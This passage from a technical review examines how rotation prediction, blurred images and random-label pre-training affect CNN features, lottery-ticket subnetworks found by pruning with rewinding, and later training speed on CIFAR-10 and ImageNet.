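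Recent methods don't need their features to record rotation. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) tested how well frozen features from several later methods could predict an image's rotation. DINO, DINOv2 and the contrastive method MoCo did poorly, which makes sense because they train networks to ignore changes to a picture. Two methods that reconstruct hidden parts of an image predicted rotation better, but were no better or worse than the best of the others at recognising classes.

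Rotation prediction is still used as an extra training task in larger systems. *V-GIFT* (2026) uses it in training models that take both pictures and text. The model receives a photograph turned by a multiple of 90 degrees and has to answer with the angle as a number. *V-GIFT* also builds a version of the training set from crops of one high-resolution picture, much as Asano and colleagues did.

### What random labels leave in the features

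Because random labels leave $p(x)$ intact, a network might still learn something about images while memorising them. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found signs of this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a small MLP for one epoch 100 times, from new random weights each time, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples right. If every example were equally hard, the counts would differ only by chance. This was true when they replaced the images with noise. With real images and random labels, some examples were consistently easier than others, so the network must have been using patterns that several images share.

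Arpit and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels and displayed its first-layer filters next to those of a network trained on true labels. They take the filters as support for the same idea, but this evidence is only visual, and they didn't run a frozen-feature test. Asano and colleagues found that the look of first-layer filters is a poor guide to how useful they are.

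In a related method, Bojanowski and Joulin trained a network to match each image to a random target vector. Gidaris and colleagues compared this method with others on ImageNet by freezing the layers up to the fifth and training nonlinear layers on top. It reached 36.0% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for untrained layers, 43.8% for RotNet and 59.7% for training with labels. Training on arbitrary targets can evidently produce useful features. But this method reassigns the targets among images during training, so similar images can end up with similar targets, which fixed random labels don't allow.

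With fixed random labels, the result can be worse than no training. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared features using a measure called information imbalance. It estimates how well distances between images in one set of features, $A$, predict distances in another, $B$:

1. For each of $N$ images, find its nearest neighbour according to $A$.
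2. Rank all the other images by their distance from it according to $B$, and note the neighbour's rank, counting from zero.
3. Average these ranks and multiply by $2/N$.

The measure is $\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\langle r^B \,|\, r^A = 0\rangle$, where $r$ is the rank. A value near 0 means that $A$ predicts $B$ well, and a value near 1 means that $A$ doesn't predict $B$ at all. The measure isn't symmetric, so if $A$ predicts $B$ better than $B$ predicts $A$, then $A$ contains more information.

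Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST digits with either true or entirely random labels, then compared the hidden features with those of an untrained network. True-label and untrained features were about equally informative. In networks with about 20 or 30 times as many weights as training images, random-label features became less informative than untrained ones as the network and the training set grew together. A new classifier trained on the true labels also did consistently worse on random-label features than on untrained ones. The difference shrank in the networks with the most weights per image but didn't disappear. Umar and colleagues conclude that the weights keep information about the random labels, which biases the features.

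Training had little room to improve on untrained features in this experiment, and even the true labels gave no clear gain in information. MNIST digits are simple, and a very wide random layer already separates them well. The experiment also doesn't cover CIFAR-10 with fully random labels. Umar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but with only some of the labels wrong. In their widest networks, the wrong labels barely affected the last hidden layer, and the damage appeared between that layer and the output. Ketha and Ramaswamy likewise found that when some labels are wrong, much of the harm occurs in the last layer.

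The experiments of Arpit and colleagues and Umar and colleagues seem to conflict, possibly because they examined different layers. Arpit and colleagues displayed the first layer of a deep network. Umar and colleagues' MNIST network had a single hidden layer, directly below the output, so that layer had to do the memorising. RotNet shows the same pattern with a more useful task. Its early blocks are nearly as good as supervised ones, while its last block is by far the worst.

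If random labels work similarly, pre-training on them would improve early layers and harm later ones. That would also fit Maennel and colleagues' results, in which random-label pre-training sometimes speeds up training on the real task. They attribute the speedup to covariance alignment, where a layer's weights come to vary along the same directions as its inputs. Training a convolutional network on fully random CIFAR-10 labels and comparing probe accuracy at every layer with that of an untrained copy would test this.

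## Accuracy of pruned networks after each kind of pre-training

Frankle and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have compared random labels, rotation prediction and blurred images using the same small network, training recipe and measure, which was accuracy after pruning. After 40 epochs of pre-training on rotation prediction, or on blurred images with true labels, small subnetworks of a ResNet-20 reached about the same accuracy as those from a network trained for 1.25 epochs on the normal task. Pre-training on random labels didn't help and eventually reduced accuracy. Rotation prediction on blurred images didn't help either.

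### Finding a subnetwork that can train alone

Engineers have long been able to delete up to 90% of a trained network's weights and, after a little more training, lose no accuracy. A network that small usually does much worse when trained from the start. But Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone to full accuracy. They looked for it by training the whole network, deleting the smallest weights, resetting the others to their original random values and repeating.

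Frankle and colleagues used a later version, called iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding:

1. Train the full network from random weights for $k$ iterations and save a copy of the weights, $W_k$.
2. Carry on to the end of training.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero, ranking all layers together.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $W_k$. This is the rewinding.
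5. Train the pruned network to the end, measure its test accuracy, and go back to step 3.

A list of ones and zeros, called the mask $m$, records which weights survive, so each round starts from $m \odot W_k$, the saved weights with the deleted ones set to zero. Every round keeps 80% of what was left. Eight rounds keep

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.168,$$

or 16.8% of the weights. ResNet-20 has 272,000 weights, so about 46,000 remain. Getting there takes nine complete training runs of 160 epochs each, so the method is a measuring instrument and saves no time.

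To test a pre-training task, Frankle and colleagues replaced $W_k$ with the weights at the end of pre-training. All later training used the true labels and normal images, including the runs that decided which weights to delete. The pre-training task therefore affects the subnetwork only through the starting weights, though these can also change the mask because they lead to different final weights.

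### Why iteration 0 is too early

Resetting pruned networks to their original random weights worked for small networks but failed for deeper ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured this failure for ResNet-20 in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The full network reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10, while a subnetwork with 16.8% of the weights, reset this way, scored 3.2 points lower. A subnetwork of the same size with randomly chosen weights did just as well (88.6%), so nine training runs gave no advantage.

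Rewinding to a slightly later point solves this. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), subnetworks rewound to iteration 500 even did better than the full network. Frankle and colleagues also found that ResNet-20 subnetworks with 16.8% of the weights match the full network if $k$ is at least 500. The benefit stops growing by about iteration 2,000. (Some of the early papers call this network ResNet-18 by mistake. The real ResNet-18, which Liu and colleagues used, has 11.2 million weights, about 41 times as many.)

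Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues explain the difference by how much the random order of the images still matters at iteration $k$. Their test goes like this:

1. Make two copies of the network at iteration $k$.
2. Train both to the end, with a different image order and different random augmentation for each.
3. Average the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and measure the error of each mixture.

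If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the final weights and $\mathcal{E}$ is the error, the barrier between them is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)\big).$$

A network counts as stable if the barrier between its two copies is below two percentage points, meaning that both ended up in the same valley of the loss. When ResNet-20 was copied at iteration 0, some mixtures of the two copies did no better than guessing. Full networks copied at iteration 2,000, about 3% of the way through training, were stable. Pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they were also stable. A plausible explanation is that a mask suits one particular valley and is of little use if the weights it starts from don't yet lead there reliably.

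The need for rewinding also depends on the training recipe. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found ResNet-20 subnetworks that matched the full network's accuracy when trained from iteration 0, even with only 8.6% of the weights left. But the full network reached only 88.8% at that learning rate, so the subnetworks had a lower accuracy to match.

### The first few thousand iterations

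Frankle and colleagues tracked ResNet-20 closely over the first ten epochs, which gives a rough timeline:

| Iteration | Epoch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | | Very large gradients; the weights move away from their starting values quickly and many change sign |
| About 200 | 0.5 | The gradients reach their smallest size |
| 400 | 1 | Test accuracy reaches 55% |
| 500 | 1.25 | The gradients settle at a stable size; subnetworks rewound to this point match the full network |
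| 2,000 | 5 | Test accuracy approaches 80%; rewinding to later points gives no further gain |
| End of training | 160 | Test accuracy reaches 91.5% |

The first 500 iterations are less than 1% of training, and the network still misclassifies a large share of the test images by then. High accuracy therefore doesn't explain why iteration 500 is a good place to start.

### Signs, shuffling and noise

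If the change over those 500 iterations had a short description, someone could write suitable weights down directly and skip the training. Earlier work on small convolutional networks had suggested one. It found that only the signs of the weights matter, and that the sizes could be almost anything. Frankle and colleagues tested this and several other candidates on ResNet-20 subnetworks. The table gives their results for iteration 500, with the typical size of the change that each test made to the weights (its standard deviation):

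| Starting weights | Size of the change | Accuracy of the subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes from iteration 500, signs from iteration 0 | 0.033 | Well above iteration 0 |
| Signs from iteration 500, sizes from iteration 0 | 0.042 | No better than iteration 0 |
| Shuffled within each filter, only among weights of the same sign | 0.049 | Much better than the plain filter shuffle |
| Shuffled within each filter | 0.092 | Slightly better than the layer shuffle |
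| Shuffled within each layer | 0.143 | No better than iteration 0 |
| Shuffled across the whole network | 0.144 | No better than iteration 0 |

Keeping only the signs of the weights from iteration 500 does not improve the pruned network's accuracy. Signs matter more by iteration 2,000, when combining the later signs with the original magnitudes works about as well as combining the later magnitudes with the original signs. Neither combination works as well as the actual weights from iteration 2,000. Only 9% of the signs change between iterations 500 and 2,000.

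Shuffling a layer's weights keeps their distribution but destroys their arrangement. A shuffled layer doesn't train as well as the original, so the arrangement matters too. The individual weights already depend on each other after only 500 iterations.

The amount of noise these tests add to the weights explains only part of the damage they do. When Frankle and colleagues added random noise directly, subnetworks at iteration 500 tolerated noise of between 0.5 and 1 times the spread of the original random weights before their accuracy fell to the level of iteration 0. At iteration 2,000 they tolerated more. Across all the tests, larger changes to the weights went with lower accuracy (the correlation was -0.67 at iteration 500 and -0.73 at iteration 2,000), so the size of the change accounts for roughly half of the variation. The sign tests are the clearest exceptions, because swapping the weights'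 signs and swapping their sizes made changes of similar magnitude but had very different effects on accuracy.

Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, dispute part of this. They attribute the failure of signs alone to the normalisation layers. Each has a scale, which starts at 1 and nearly always stays positive, and an offset, which starts at 0 and so has no sign to preserve. Keeping only the signs of these parameters loses their learned values. On CIFAR-100, they kept the trained normalisation parameters and the signs of all other weights, but randomised the sizes of those weights. The subnetwork, with about 9% of the full network's parameters, still trained to the same loss valley as before.

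The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the signs came from different stages of training. Oh and colleagues took theirs from a network that had been through many full rounds of training and pruning, while Frankle and colleagues took theirs from iteration 500. Signs from the end of training can store a lot that the network hadn't yet learned by iteration 500, which is only 1.25 epochs in. Oh and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that signs are useless in deeper networks, but they don't show how to obtain the iteration-500 weights without training.

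### The pre-training conditions

Frankle and colleagues tested which kinds of pre-training produce starting weights as good as those from 500 iterations of normal training. They trained the full ResNet-20 on each altered task for various numbers of epochs, then pruned it as before. They compared the resulting subnetworks with ones rewound to iteration 0 and to iteration 500 of normal training, and ran every experiment with five random seeds.

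| Pre-training task | Result for ResNet-20 subnetworks |
|---|---|
| Random labels, up to 10 epochs | No better than iteration 0 |
| Random labels, longer | Worse than iteration 0 |
| Rotation prediction, 40 epochs | About as good as iteration 500 |
| 4x blur with true labels, 40 epochs | About as good as iteration 500 |
| 4x blur with rotation prediction, any length they tried | Barely distinguishable from iteration 0 |

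Neither random-label training nor rotation prediction uses the true labels, but rotation prediction still gave the network a good start. Frankle and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are enough to prevent the learning that normally happens early in training.

That is probably right, but random labels also differ from rotation labels in that no general rule connects them to the images. Rotation labels reward the network for finding features that many images share, while random labels mostly reward it for telling individual images apart. The harm could therefore come from the pressure to memorise rather than from wrong labels, such as "frog" for a truck. Pre-training on learnable but misleading labels would separate these explanations, and label permutation comes close to that. Achille and colleagues found no lasting loss of final accuracy after permutation, which suggests that memorisation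 is the problem, though they didn't prune their networks.

The 4x blur leaves only one sixteenth of the original number of pixel values. Pre-training on the blurred images with their true labels still gave the network a good start, but it took 40 epochs rather than 1.25.

The two successes suggest that a network needs either the true labels or the fine image detail, but not both. Combining blur with rotation prediction removes both, and no amount of pre-training on this combined task helped ResNet-20. VGG-13, an older convolutional design, did produce trainable subnetworks after the combined task. Frankle and colleagues infer that architectures differ in how sensitive they are to losing labels and image content.

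Size may explain the difference as well as architecture does. VGG-13 has 9.42 million weights, so a subnetwork with 16.8% of them has about 1.6 million, nearly six times as many as the whole of ResNet-20. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks with Self-Supervision* (Caron, Morcos and colleagues, 2020) reports that most weights in large networks trained on CIFAR-10 shrink to zero on their own, about 80% in a ResNet-18 and 85% in a VGG-19. Pruning such a network to 16.8% of its weights therefore removes few that it was using. The paper used a different optimiser, so its figures may not carry over exactly, but they are a reason to trust the ResNet-20 results more than those for the bigger networks.

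### Pre-training a network that is already pruned

In all of these conditions, Frankle and colleagues pre-trained the full network and then pruned it. They also tried pruning first, because sparse networks are hard to train and starting with an easier task might help. They pre-trained three kinds of ResNet-20 subnetwork on rotation prediction for 40 epochs before training them on the true labels: ones from the normal pruning procedure, ones with the same mask but new random weights, and ones with randomly chosen masks.

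None of the pre-trained subnetworks was more accurate than one rewound to iteration 0. Rotation pre-training lowered the final accuracy of a subnetwork that started from the good weights of iteration 500. Frankle and colleagues conclude that pre-training can stand in for early supervised training only if the mask has a suitable structure.

This fits the idea that a mask is specific to one valley of the loss landscape. Frankle and colleagues chose the mask for iteration 500 by training from the weights at that iteration, and 40 epochs on another task probably move the weights out of that valley. This is an inference, because they didn't measure whether the subnetwork had left its valley. A simpler possibility is that 46,000 weights are too few to learn rotation prediction well.

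Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Tickets Hypothesis for Supervised and Self-supervised Pre-training in Computer Vision*, found a similar dependence between masks and pre-trained weights in a much larger network, a ResNet-50 that they pruned for CIFAR-100. When they started from random or early weights, it made little difference whether they used the mask they had found or a random one. With weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a random mask did substantially worse, and so did a mask with a tenth of its entries flipped. They argue that pre-trained weights are already highly structured and that the wrong mask breaks the structure.

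### Whether early learning needs the task

Frankle and colleagues write that learning in this phase "does not require task-specific information", and suggest that rewinding may be unnecessary for a network with the right pre-training. They base the first claim almost entirely on the rotation experiment, where a network that had never seen a class label reached a starting point as good as the one at iteration 500. This is good evidence that class labels aren't necessary, but there are several reasons to doubt the wider claim about task-specific information.

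In 500 iterations with true labels, the network processes 64,000 images. In 40 epochs of rotation prediction, it processes two million, about 31 times as many, and this pre-training lasts a quarter as long as the whole of main training. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that labels must add important information, because they speed up the process so much.

Wang and colleagues' work on frozen features suggests that rotation prediction rewards some of the same features as class labels do. Predicting whether an image is blurred also requires no class labels, but it taught their network almost nothing about classes. Frankle and colleagues describe the rotation result as showing that $p(x)$ may be sufficient, but they tested $p(x)$ together with a well-chosen prediction task.

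Pre-training on rotation prediction with blurred images failed in ResNet-20, even though blurred photographs keep much of their general structure and rotation prediction had already worked as a way to learn from images without labels. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a network needs only general familiarity with images early on. Either the useful early features are fairly specific and depend on fine detail when there are no labels, or blurred rotation prediction is so slow that even the longest run was too short. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

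Frankle and colleagues compared the accuracy of subnetworks, not the pre-trained weights themselves, so 40 epochs of rotation prediction may lead to a quite different state from 500 iterations of normal training, even if the later accuracy is similar. Their word "approximates" can only refer to that accuracy.

Caron and colleagues approached the question from the other side by doing the pruning itself without labels. They ran the whole procedure, including the training that decides which weights to delete, on rotation prediction, and brought in the true labels only to retrain the finished subnetwork. They could then judge the mask and the rewound weights separately:

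- With new random weights, masks from rotation prediction were as good as masks from supervised training, and far better than random masks.
- With rewound weights, the supervised subnetworks improved markedly, while the rotation subnetworks improved only slightly or not at all.

The labels affected the early weights but did not seem to affect the pruning mask. On ImageNet, pruning with labels for 10% of the images gave better starting weights than pruning with rotation prediction on all the images. The gap between the two kinds of starting weights was small when Caron and colleagues pruned only the first convolutional layers, and much larger when they pruned the later ones. Frozen RotNet features show the same pattern, since the early blocks are nearly as good as supervised ones and the late blocks are poor.

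This result conflicts less than it first appears to with the finding that rotation prediction can replace early supervised training. For CIFAR-10, Caron and colleagues rewound to the end of the first epoch, which is only about 98 iterations at their batch size of 512, whereas Frankle and colleagues needed around 16,000 iterations of rotation prediction. A network that has barely begun to learn about rotations is unlikely to provide good weights. Caron and colleagues also note that their results are particularly sensitive to the rewinding point.

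Chen and colleagues provide the best support for the other claim, that good enough pre-training can replace rewinding. They started from ResNet-50s fully pre-trained on ImageNet, either with labels or with one of two label-free methods, SimCLR and MoCo. With each kind of pre-training, they could delete 91.4% of the weights without losing accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the resulting subnetworks did better than ones rewound to an early point in ordinary CIFAR-10 training. When they instead chose the masks by training on CIFAR-10, they could delete up to 98.2% of the weights after pre-training with labels, 91.4% after SimCLR and 73.8% after MoCo.

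Labels were thus unnecessary there too, though they allowed the deepest pruning. But these networks had learned from more than a million photographs, all larger than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show that a network can get the same benefit from CIFAR-10 images alone.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of pre-training conditions since 2020, but later researchers have kept using rewinding. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) both still treat a short stretch of normal training as the standard requirement for deeper networks, and neither replaces those early supervised iterations with an altered task. The 2025 paper proposes a different way to search for the mask, which gives subnetworks close to initialization that are at least comparable in accuracy to the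 rewound ones.

### Easy examples and wrong labels

*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), by Paul, Larsen and colleagues including Frankle, is the closest thing to a follow-up. They kept the task the same and varied which images the network saw before the rewinding point. Their ResNet-20 reached a good starting point after 400 iterations on all of CIFAR-10, but not after 200. They then examined what the network could learn in 200 iterations on a small part of the dataset.

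To rank images by difficulty, they used a score called EL2N. For an image $x$ with label $y$ it is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(w_t, x) - y \rVert_2,$$

where $p(w_t, x)$ is the list of ten probabilities that a network gives early in training, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Paul and colleagues averaged the score over ten networks that had trained for 20 epochs. A low score means that the networks quickly became confident in the given label, so the image is easy.

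The choice of images made a large difference:

- A small random subset, repeated as often as necessary, was as good as the whole dataset for the same number of iterations.
- The easiest images gave as good a start in 200 iterations as the whole dataset gave in 400.
- The hardest images were little better than no pre-training.

Hard images matter most for final accuracy when a full network trains on a reduced dataset, so the beginning of training seems to have different requirements. However, many recipes start with a learning-rate warmup, in which the rate climbs gradually to its full value to keep training stable. Paul and colleagues found that using only easy images in that stage did more harm than using random or hard ones.

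Paul and colleagues randomised the labels of 10% or 50% of the images during pre-training, then used the true labels to find the mask and train the subnetwork. Because a random label is sometimes correct by chance, about 9% or 45% of the labels were wrong. Randomising more labels made the pre-trained weights a worse starting point, and with 50% randomised they were no better than random weights.

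The condition with half the labels redrawn makes the case against random labels much stronger than the all-random condition alone. About 27,500 images, or 55%, still had the right label. Paul and colleagues had already found that far fewer correct examples are enough, so a shortage of correct labels can't explain why the benefit disappeared. The wrong labels must interfere with what the network learns from the right ones. The benefit came back when Paul and colleagues picked the easiest images from the corrupted dataset, because wrongly labelled images tend to get high difficulty scores and so were mostly excluded.

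It is less clear why easy images help so much. Paul and colleagues found that easy batches usually produced larger gradients, which contradicts the idea that easy images help by producing small gradients and so keeping the early steps small. They suspect that easy images push the weights in similar directions, so the pushes add up. If so, wrong labels may push the weights in conflicting directions that largely cancel. That would explain both results, though it goes beyond what they tested.

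The barrier between two copies of the full network, averaged over the training images, predicted the accuracy of the later subnetworks better than the full network's own accuracy at the end of pre-training did. Pre-training on easy images lowered this barrier about as much in half the iterations. If 40 epochs of rotation prediction also lowered it, that would tie the label-free result to the same mechanism.

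The evidence for the claim that early learning needs no task-specific information is mixed. Labels aren't strictly necessary, but clear, correct labels get the network to a good starting point faster than any other method tried, and enough wrong labels remove the benefit entirely.

### The recipes compared

Forty epochs of blur gave Frankle and colleagues a useful start, while 40 epochs is roughly where Achille and colleagues began to see severe damage. Random labels hurt Frankle and colleagues' subnetworks, while the networks of Liu and colleagues recovered from them completely under the full recipe. The three groups trained their networks quite differently:

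| | Frankle and colleagues | Achille and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | ResNet-20 | All-CNN | ResNet-18 and three others |
| Learning rate at the start of main training | 0.1 | 0.015 after 40 blurred epochs | 0.1 |
| Length of main training | 160 epochs | 160 epochs | 350 epochs |
| Momentum | 0.9 | None listed | None or 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.001 | None or 0.0005 |
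| Augmentation | Crops and flips | Shifts and flips | None, or crops and flips |
| Measure | Accuracy after pruning | Final accuracy | Final accuracy |

The learning rate of 0.1 for Frankle and colleagues is inferred. They write that they trained the network after pre-training as if its weights were the original initialization, which implies that the learning rate schedule restarted from the beginning.

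The different outcomes for blur are probably due mainly to the learning rate. Frankle and colleagues' networks began main training at nearly seven times the learning rate that Achille and colleagues' networks were using after 40 blurred epochs, and momentum made Frankle and colleagues' steps even larger. In Pawlak's experiments, a restart removed most of the damage from blur, which supports this explanation. Nobody has run the pruning experiment without a restart, so the explanation is still a guess.

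The two studies also used different baselines. Achille and colleagues compared networks first trained on blurred images with a full network trained only on sharp ones, so blur could lower accuracy much more than it could raise it. Frankle and colleagues tested whether pre-training on blurred images was better than random starting weights for a small subnetwork. That baseline is much easier to beat, since random weights leave the subnetwork about three points short. A network could lose a little final accuracy from early blur and still do better than one with random starting weights.

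The results for random labels are harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues also began main training at a learning rate of 0.1 and still lost almost 29 points of accuracy with plain SGD, so restarting the learning rate isn't enough to undo the damage. They erased it by using augmentation, weight decay and momentum together. Frankle and colleagues used all three and restarted the learning rate, but longer random-label training still left their subnetworks worse than random weights did.

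The simplest explanation is that a subnetwork with 46,000 weights has too few spare weights to compensate for a bad start, as a full network can. Random-label training also tends to enlarge weights for reasons unrelated to the real task. Since the pruning procedure keeps the largest weights, it could keep some that grew through memorisation and remove more useful ones. Frankle and colleagues didn't test either idea.

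The strength of the training recipe may also matter. On Das and colleagues' weight-decay clock, with momentum counted, Frankle and colleagues' main training reaches about 3.3 and Liu and colleagues' full recipe reaches about 31, although the two recipes have the same ingredients. In Das and colleagues' runs, the influence of the starting weights had nearly vanished at 4.7. The clock is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Frankle and colleagues' networks may have kept more of the effects of random labels even before any pruning.

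Pre-training on random labels can still help a full network, even if the resulting weights are a poor starting point for a small subnetwork. Maennel and colleagues found that networks pre-trained this way often learn a new task faster than networks that start from random weights.

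## Training speed after random-label pre-training

A network that has already memorised random labels usually memorises new ones faster than a network with random weights does, and it often fits true labels faster too. The speed-up is in training accuracy, and final test accuracy often falls after the same pre-training. Part of the speed-up occurs because pre-training enlarges the weights, and larger weights can speed up later training regardless of what the network has learned.

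### Reshuffled labels and video clips

Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training*, tested a suggestion by Li and colleagues that fitting random labels makes a network develop a general structure for memorising. They trained a network on random labels and reshuffled the labels after every fixed number of epochs, so that it had to memorise a new set each time. The network learned the first set very slowly and every later set much faster.

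Random labels cost nothing, so they also tried this as a cheap form of pre-training. They used C3D, a convolutional network whose filters slide over time as well as over the picture, on video clips where the task is to name the action. They gave every clip in one dataset a random class, trained the network on it for 200 epochs, and then trained it on a different dataset with the true labels:

| Main training | Random-label pre-training | Accuracy without pre-training | Accuracy with pre-training |
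|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 (13,320 clips, 101 actions) | HMDB51 | 32.9% | 34.6% |
| HMDB51 (6,766 clips, 51 actions) | UCF-101 | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| Kinetics (about 300,000 clips, 400 actions) | 40% of Sports-1M | 35.0% | 40.2% |

The two small gains could be due to chance, because Pondenkandath and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. The 5.2-point gain on Kinetics is harder to attribute to chance. Pre-training on Sports-1M with its correct labels reached 69.8%, so random labels gave about 15% of the improvement that correct labels did, although the correctly labelled run also used two and a half times as many videos. Pondenkandath and colleagues did not control for the size of the weights, so the network may have gained from larger weights as well as from anything it had learned about videos.

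### A faster case and a slower case

Maennel and colleagues did control for weight size. Their main example on CIFAR-10 went like this:

1. Give 20,000 images random classes. The number of classes need not be ten.
2. Train VGG16, here with 13 convolutional layers and an output layer, on these images.
3. Replace the output layer with a new random one, and scale the weights of every other layer back to their initial norm.
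4. Train on 25,000 other images for 200 epochs, with either the true labels or ten new random classes. The learning rate starts again from its original value.

The control was the same network trained from random weights on the 25,000 images, with the same settings. Both networks were trained using SGD with momentum, without augmentation or weight decay.

The rescaling in step 3 matters because SGD can keep lowering the usual training loss by enlarging the weights, even when the network already classifies every image correctly. Larger weights make the network's predictions more confident, which reduces the loss. In a small convolutional network, later training was even faster without the rescaling, so a comparison that left it out would have exaggerated the benefit of pre-training.

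In one set-up, the pre-trained VGG16 learned both the true and the random labels faster than the control. In another, it learned both more slowly. Maennel and colleagues describe the set-ups as differing in the scale of the initial weights and the number of random classes. Their list of settings also shows a different length of pre-training and a slightly different learning rate (0.01 in the faster case and 0.009 in the slower one), so the comparison cannot identify which change was responsible. Their other examples don't settle it either:

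| Network | Initial scale | Random classes | Pre-training images | Pre-training epochs | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.526 | 5 | 20,000 | 120 | Faster |
| VGG16 | 0.612 | 50 | 20,000 | 80 | Slower |
| Small network, three convolutional layers | 0.518 | 25 | 15,000 | 40 | Faster |
| Small network, two convolutional layers, narrow | 1.218 | 2 | 10,000 | 100 | Slower |
| ResNet-18, weights not rescaled | 0.671 | 50 | 25,000 | 80 | Faster |

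An initial scale of 0.5 means the random starting weights are half their standard size. Training slowed with both the largest and the smallest number of classes in the table, so the number of classes alone can't explain the difference in speed. Among the rescaled networks, the faster ones started with smaller weights, but four examples that the researchers picked as illustrations are weak evidence for a rule. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Maennel and colleagues complained that it did not specify when each case arises.

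### Faster training with lower test accuracy

Final test accuracy on the true labels was lower than the control's in both VGG16 cases. Maennel and colleagues mention this but do not investigate it. The network that reached high training accuracy sooner than the control still classified new images less well, so faster training does not imply better generalisation.

The drop resembles the one that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas found with plain SGD, where test accuracy fell to 56.0%. They recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy with momentum, which Maennel and colleagues also used. But Maennel and colleagues' learning rate was ten times lower, so their steps were about as large as those of plain SGD at a rate of 0.1. Their networks kept some of the damage, as expected if larger steps repair it. The drop occurred even after rescaling the weights and replacing the output layer, so oversized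 weights at the start of main training can't be the whole cause.

In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, however, several VGG16 networks that kept only the first pre-trained layer reached higher final test accuracy than their controls. A further set with a wider range of settings did not reproduce this. On ImageNet, pre-training VGG16 on 500,000 randomly labelled images sometimes raised test accuracy slightly. Pondenkandath and colleagues also saw their largest gain with their largest dataset, so the amount of data may matter, but neither group varied it while keeping everything else fixed.

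### How often pre-training speeds up training

Maennel and colleagues trained 3,120 small convolutional networks, VGG16s and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to see how common the two cases are. They drew the learning rate, the initial scale and several other settings at random. For each combination of settings, they compared pre-trained and untrained starts by the area under the accuracy curve, which is larger when accuracy rises sooner. They conclude that pre-training on random labels very often speeds up later training and rarely slows it down. Keeping more of the pre-trained layers generally gave a larger gain.

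The evidence that pre-training speeds up ResNet-18 is weaker than it first appears. All the ResNet-18 runs on ImageNet were faster after pre-training, as were most of those on CIFAR-10. Maennel and colleagues say that the speed-up survives rescaling the weights in both VGG16 and ResNet-18, but they never rescaled ResNet-18, because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions. In their smaller set of ImageNet experiments, ResNet-18 was the only architecture that gained anything. So after rescaling, the speed-up is well supported on CIFAR-10 but unreliable on ImageNet.

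Another NeurIPS reviewer recommended testing augmentation, since almost all practical training uses it. These experiments can't show whether the speed-up would remain with augmentation.

### Units that stop responding

Maennel and colleagues attribute the slower case to ReLU units becoming inactive. When a ReLU unit's input is negative, its output and gradient are both zero. If this happens for every image, the unit contributes nothing and SGD can no longer change its incoming weights.

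Researchers counted how many of 5,000 images held out from training activated each unit at initialization, after pre-training and after main training. The two VGG16 networks had identical distributions of these counts at initialization. In the network that trained more slowly, far fewer units responded by the end, and the later layers lost the most. In smaller networks, which the researchers tracked throughout training, activity dropped abruptly when the labels changed and did not recover.

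They suggest that the later layers specialise in the random labels, so that each unit responds to fewer and fewer images. When the labels change, many of these units switch off, leaving the network less capacity for the new task. The early layers may still be useful, but this loss hides the benefit.

Maennel and colleagues tested whether lost capacity causes the slowdown by varying the width of the fully connected layer in the small network with two convolutional layers. They tried 64, 128 and 1,024 units, and the slowdown was smaller with wider layers. This supports their explanation, although wide networks also tend to train better for other reasons.

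They compare the loss of active units to the critical periods that Achille and colleagues found with blurred images, but they did not run a blur experiment. A reviewer who recommended accepting the paper still could not fully follow the connection after reading their reply.

### Why a change of labels switches units off

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, give a more detailed account of how units switch off. They studied networks that learn a long sequence of tasks, each with new random labels for the same 1,200 images. Their argument runs as follows:

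1. While a network memorises a set of labels, its output layer comes to match them. A unit that is active for an image pushes the prediction towards that image's current label.
2. When the labels change, those predictions are confidently wrong. The quickest way to reduce the error is to turn down the units that produced them.
3. This lowers the units' inputs on average, and it happens again at every change of labels.
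4. Once a ReLU unit's input is negative for most images, its gradient is mostly zero and it learns slowly or not at all.

In a simplified network with one hidden layer, the average downward push on unit $i$ is

$$\kappa\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\sum_{n} K_n\,\varphi'(z_{in})\,\varphi(z_{in}),$$

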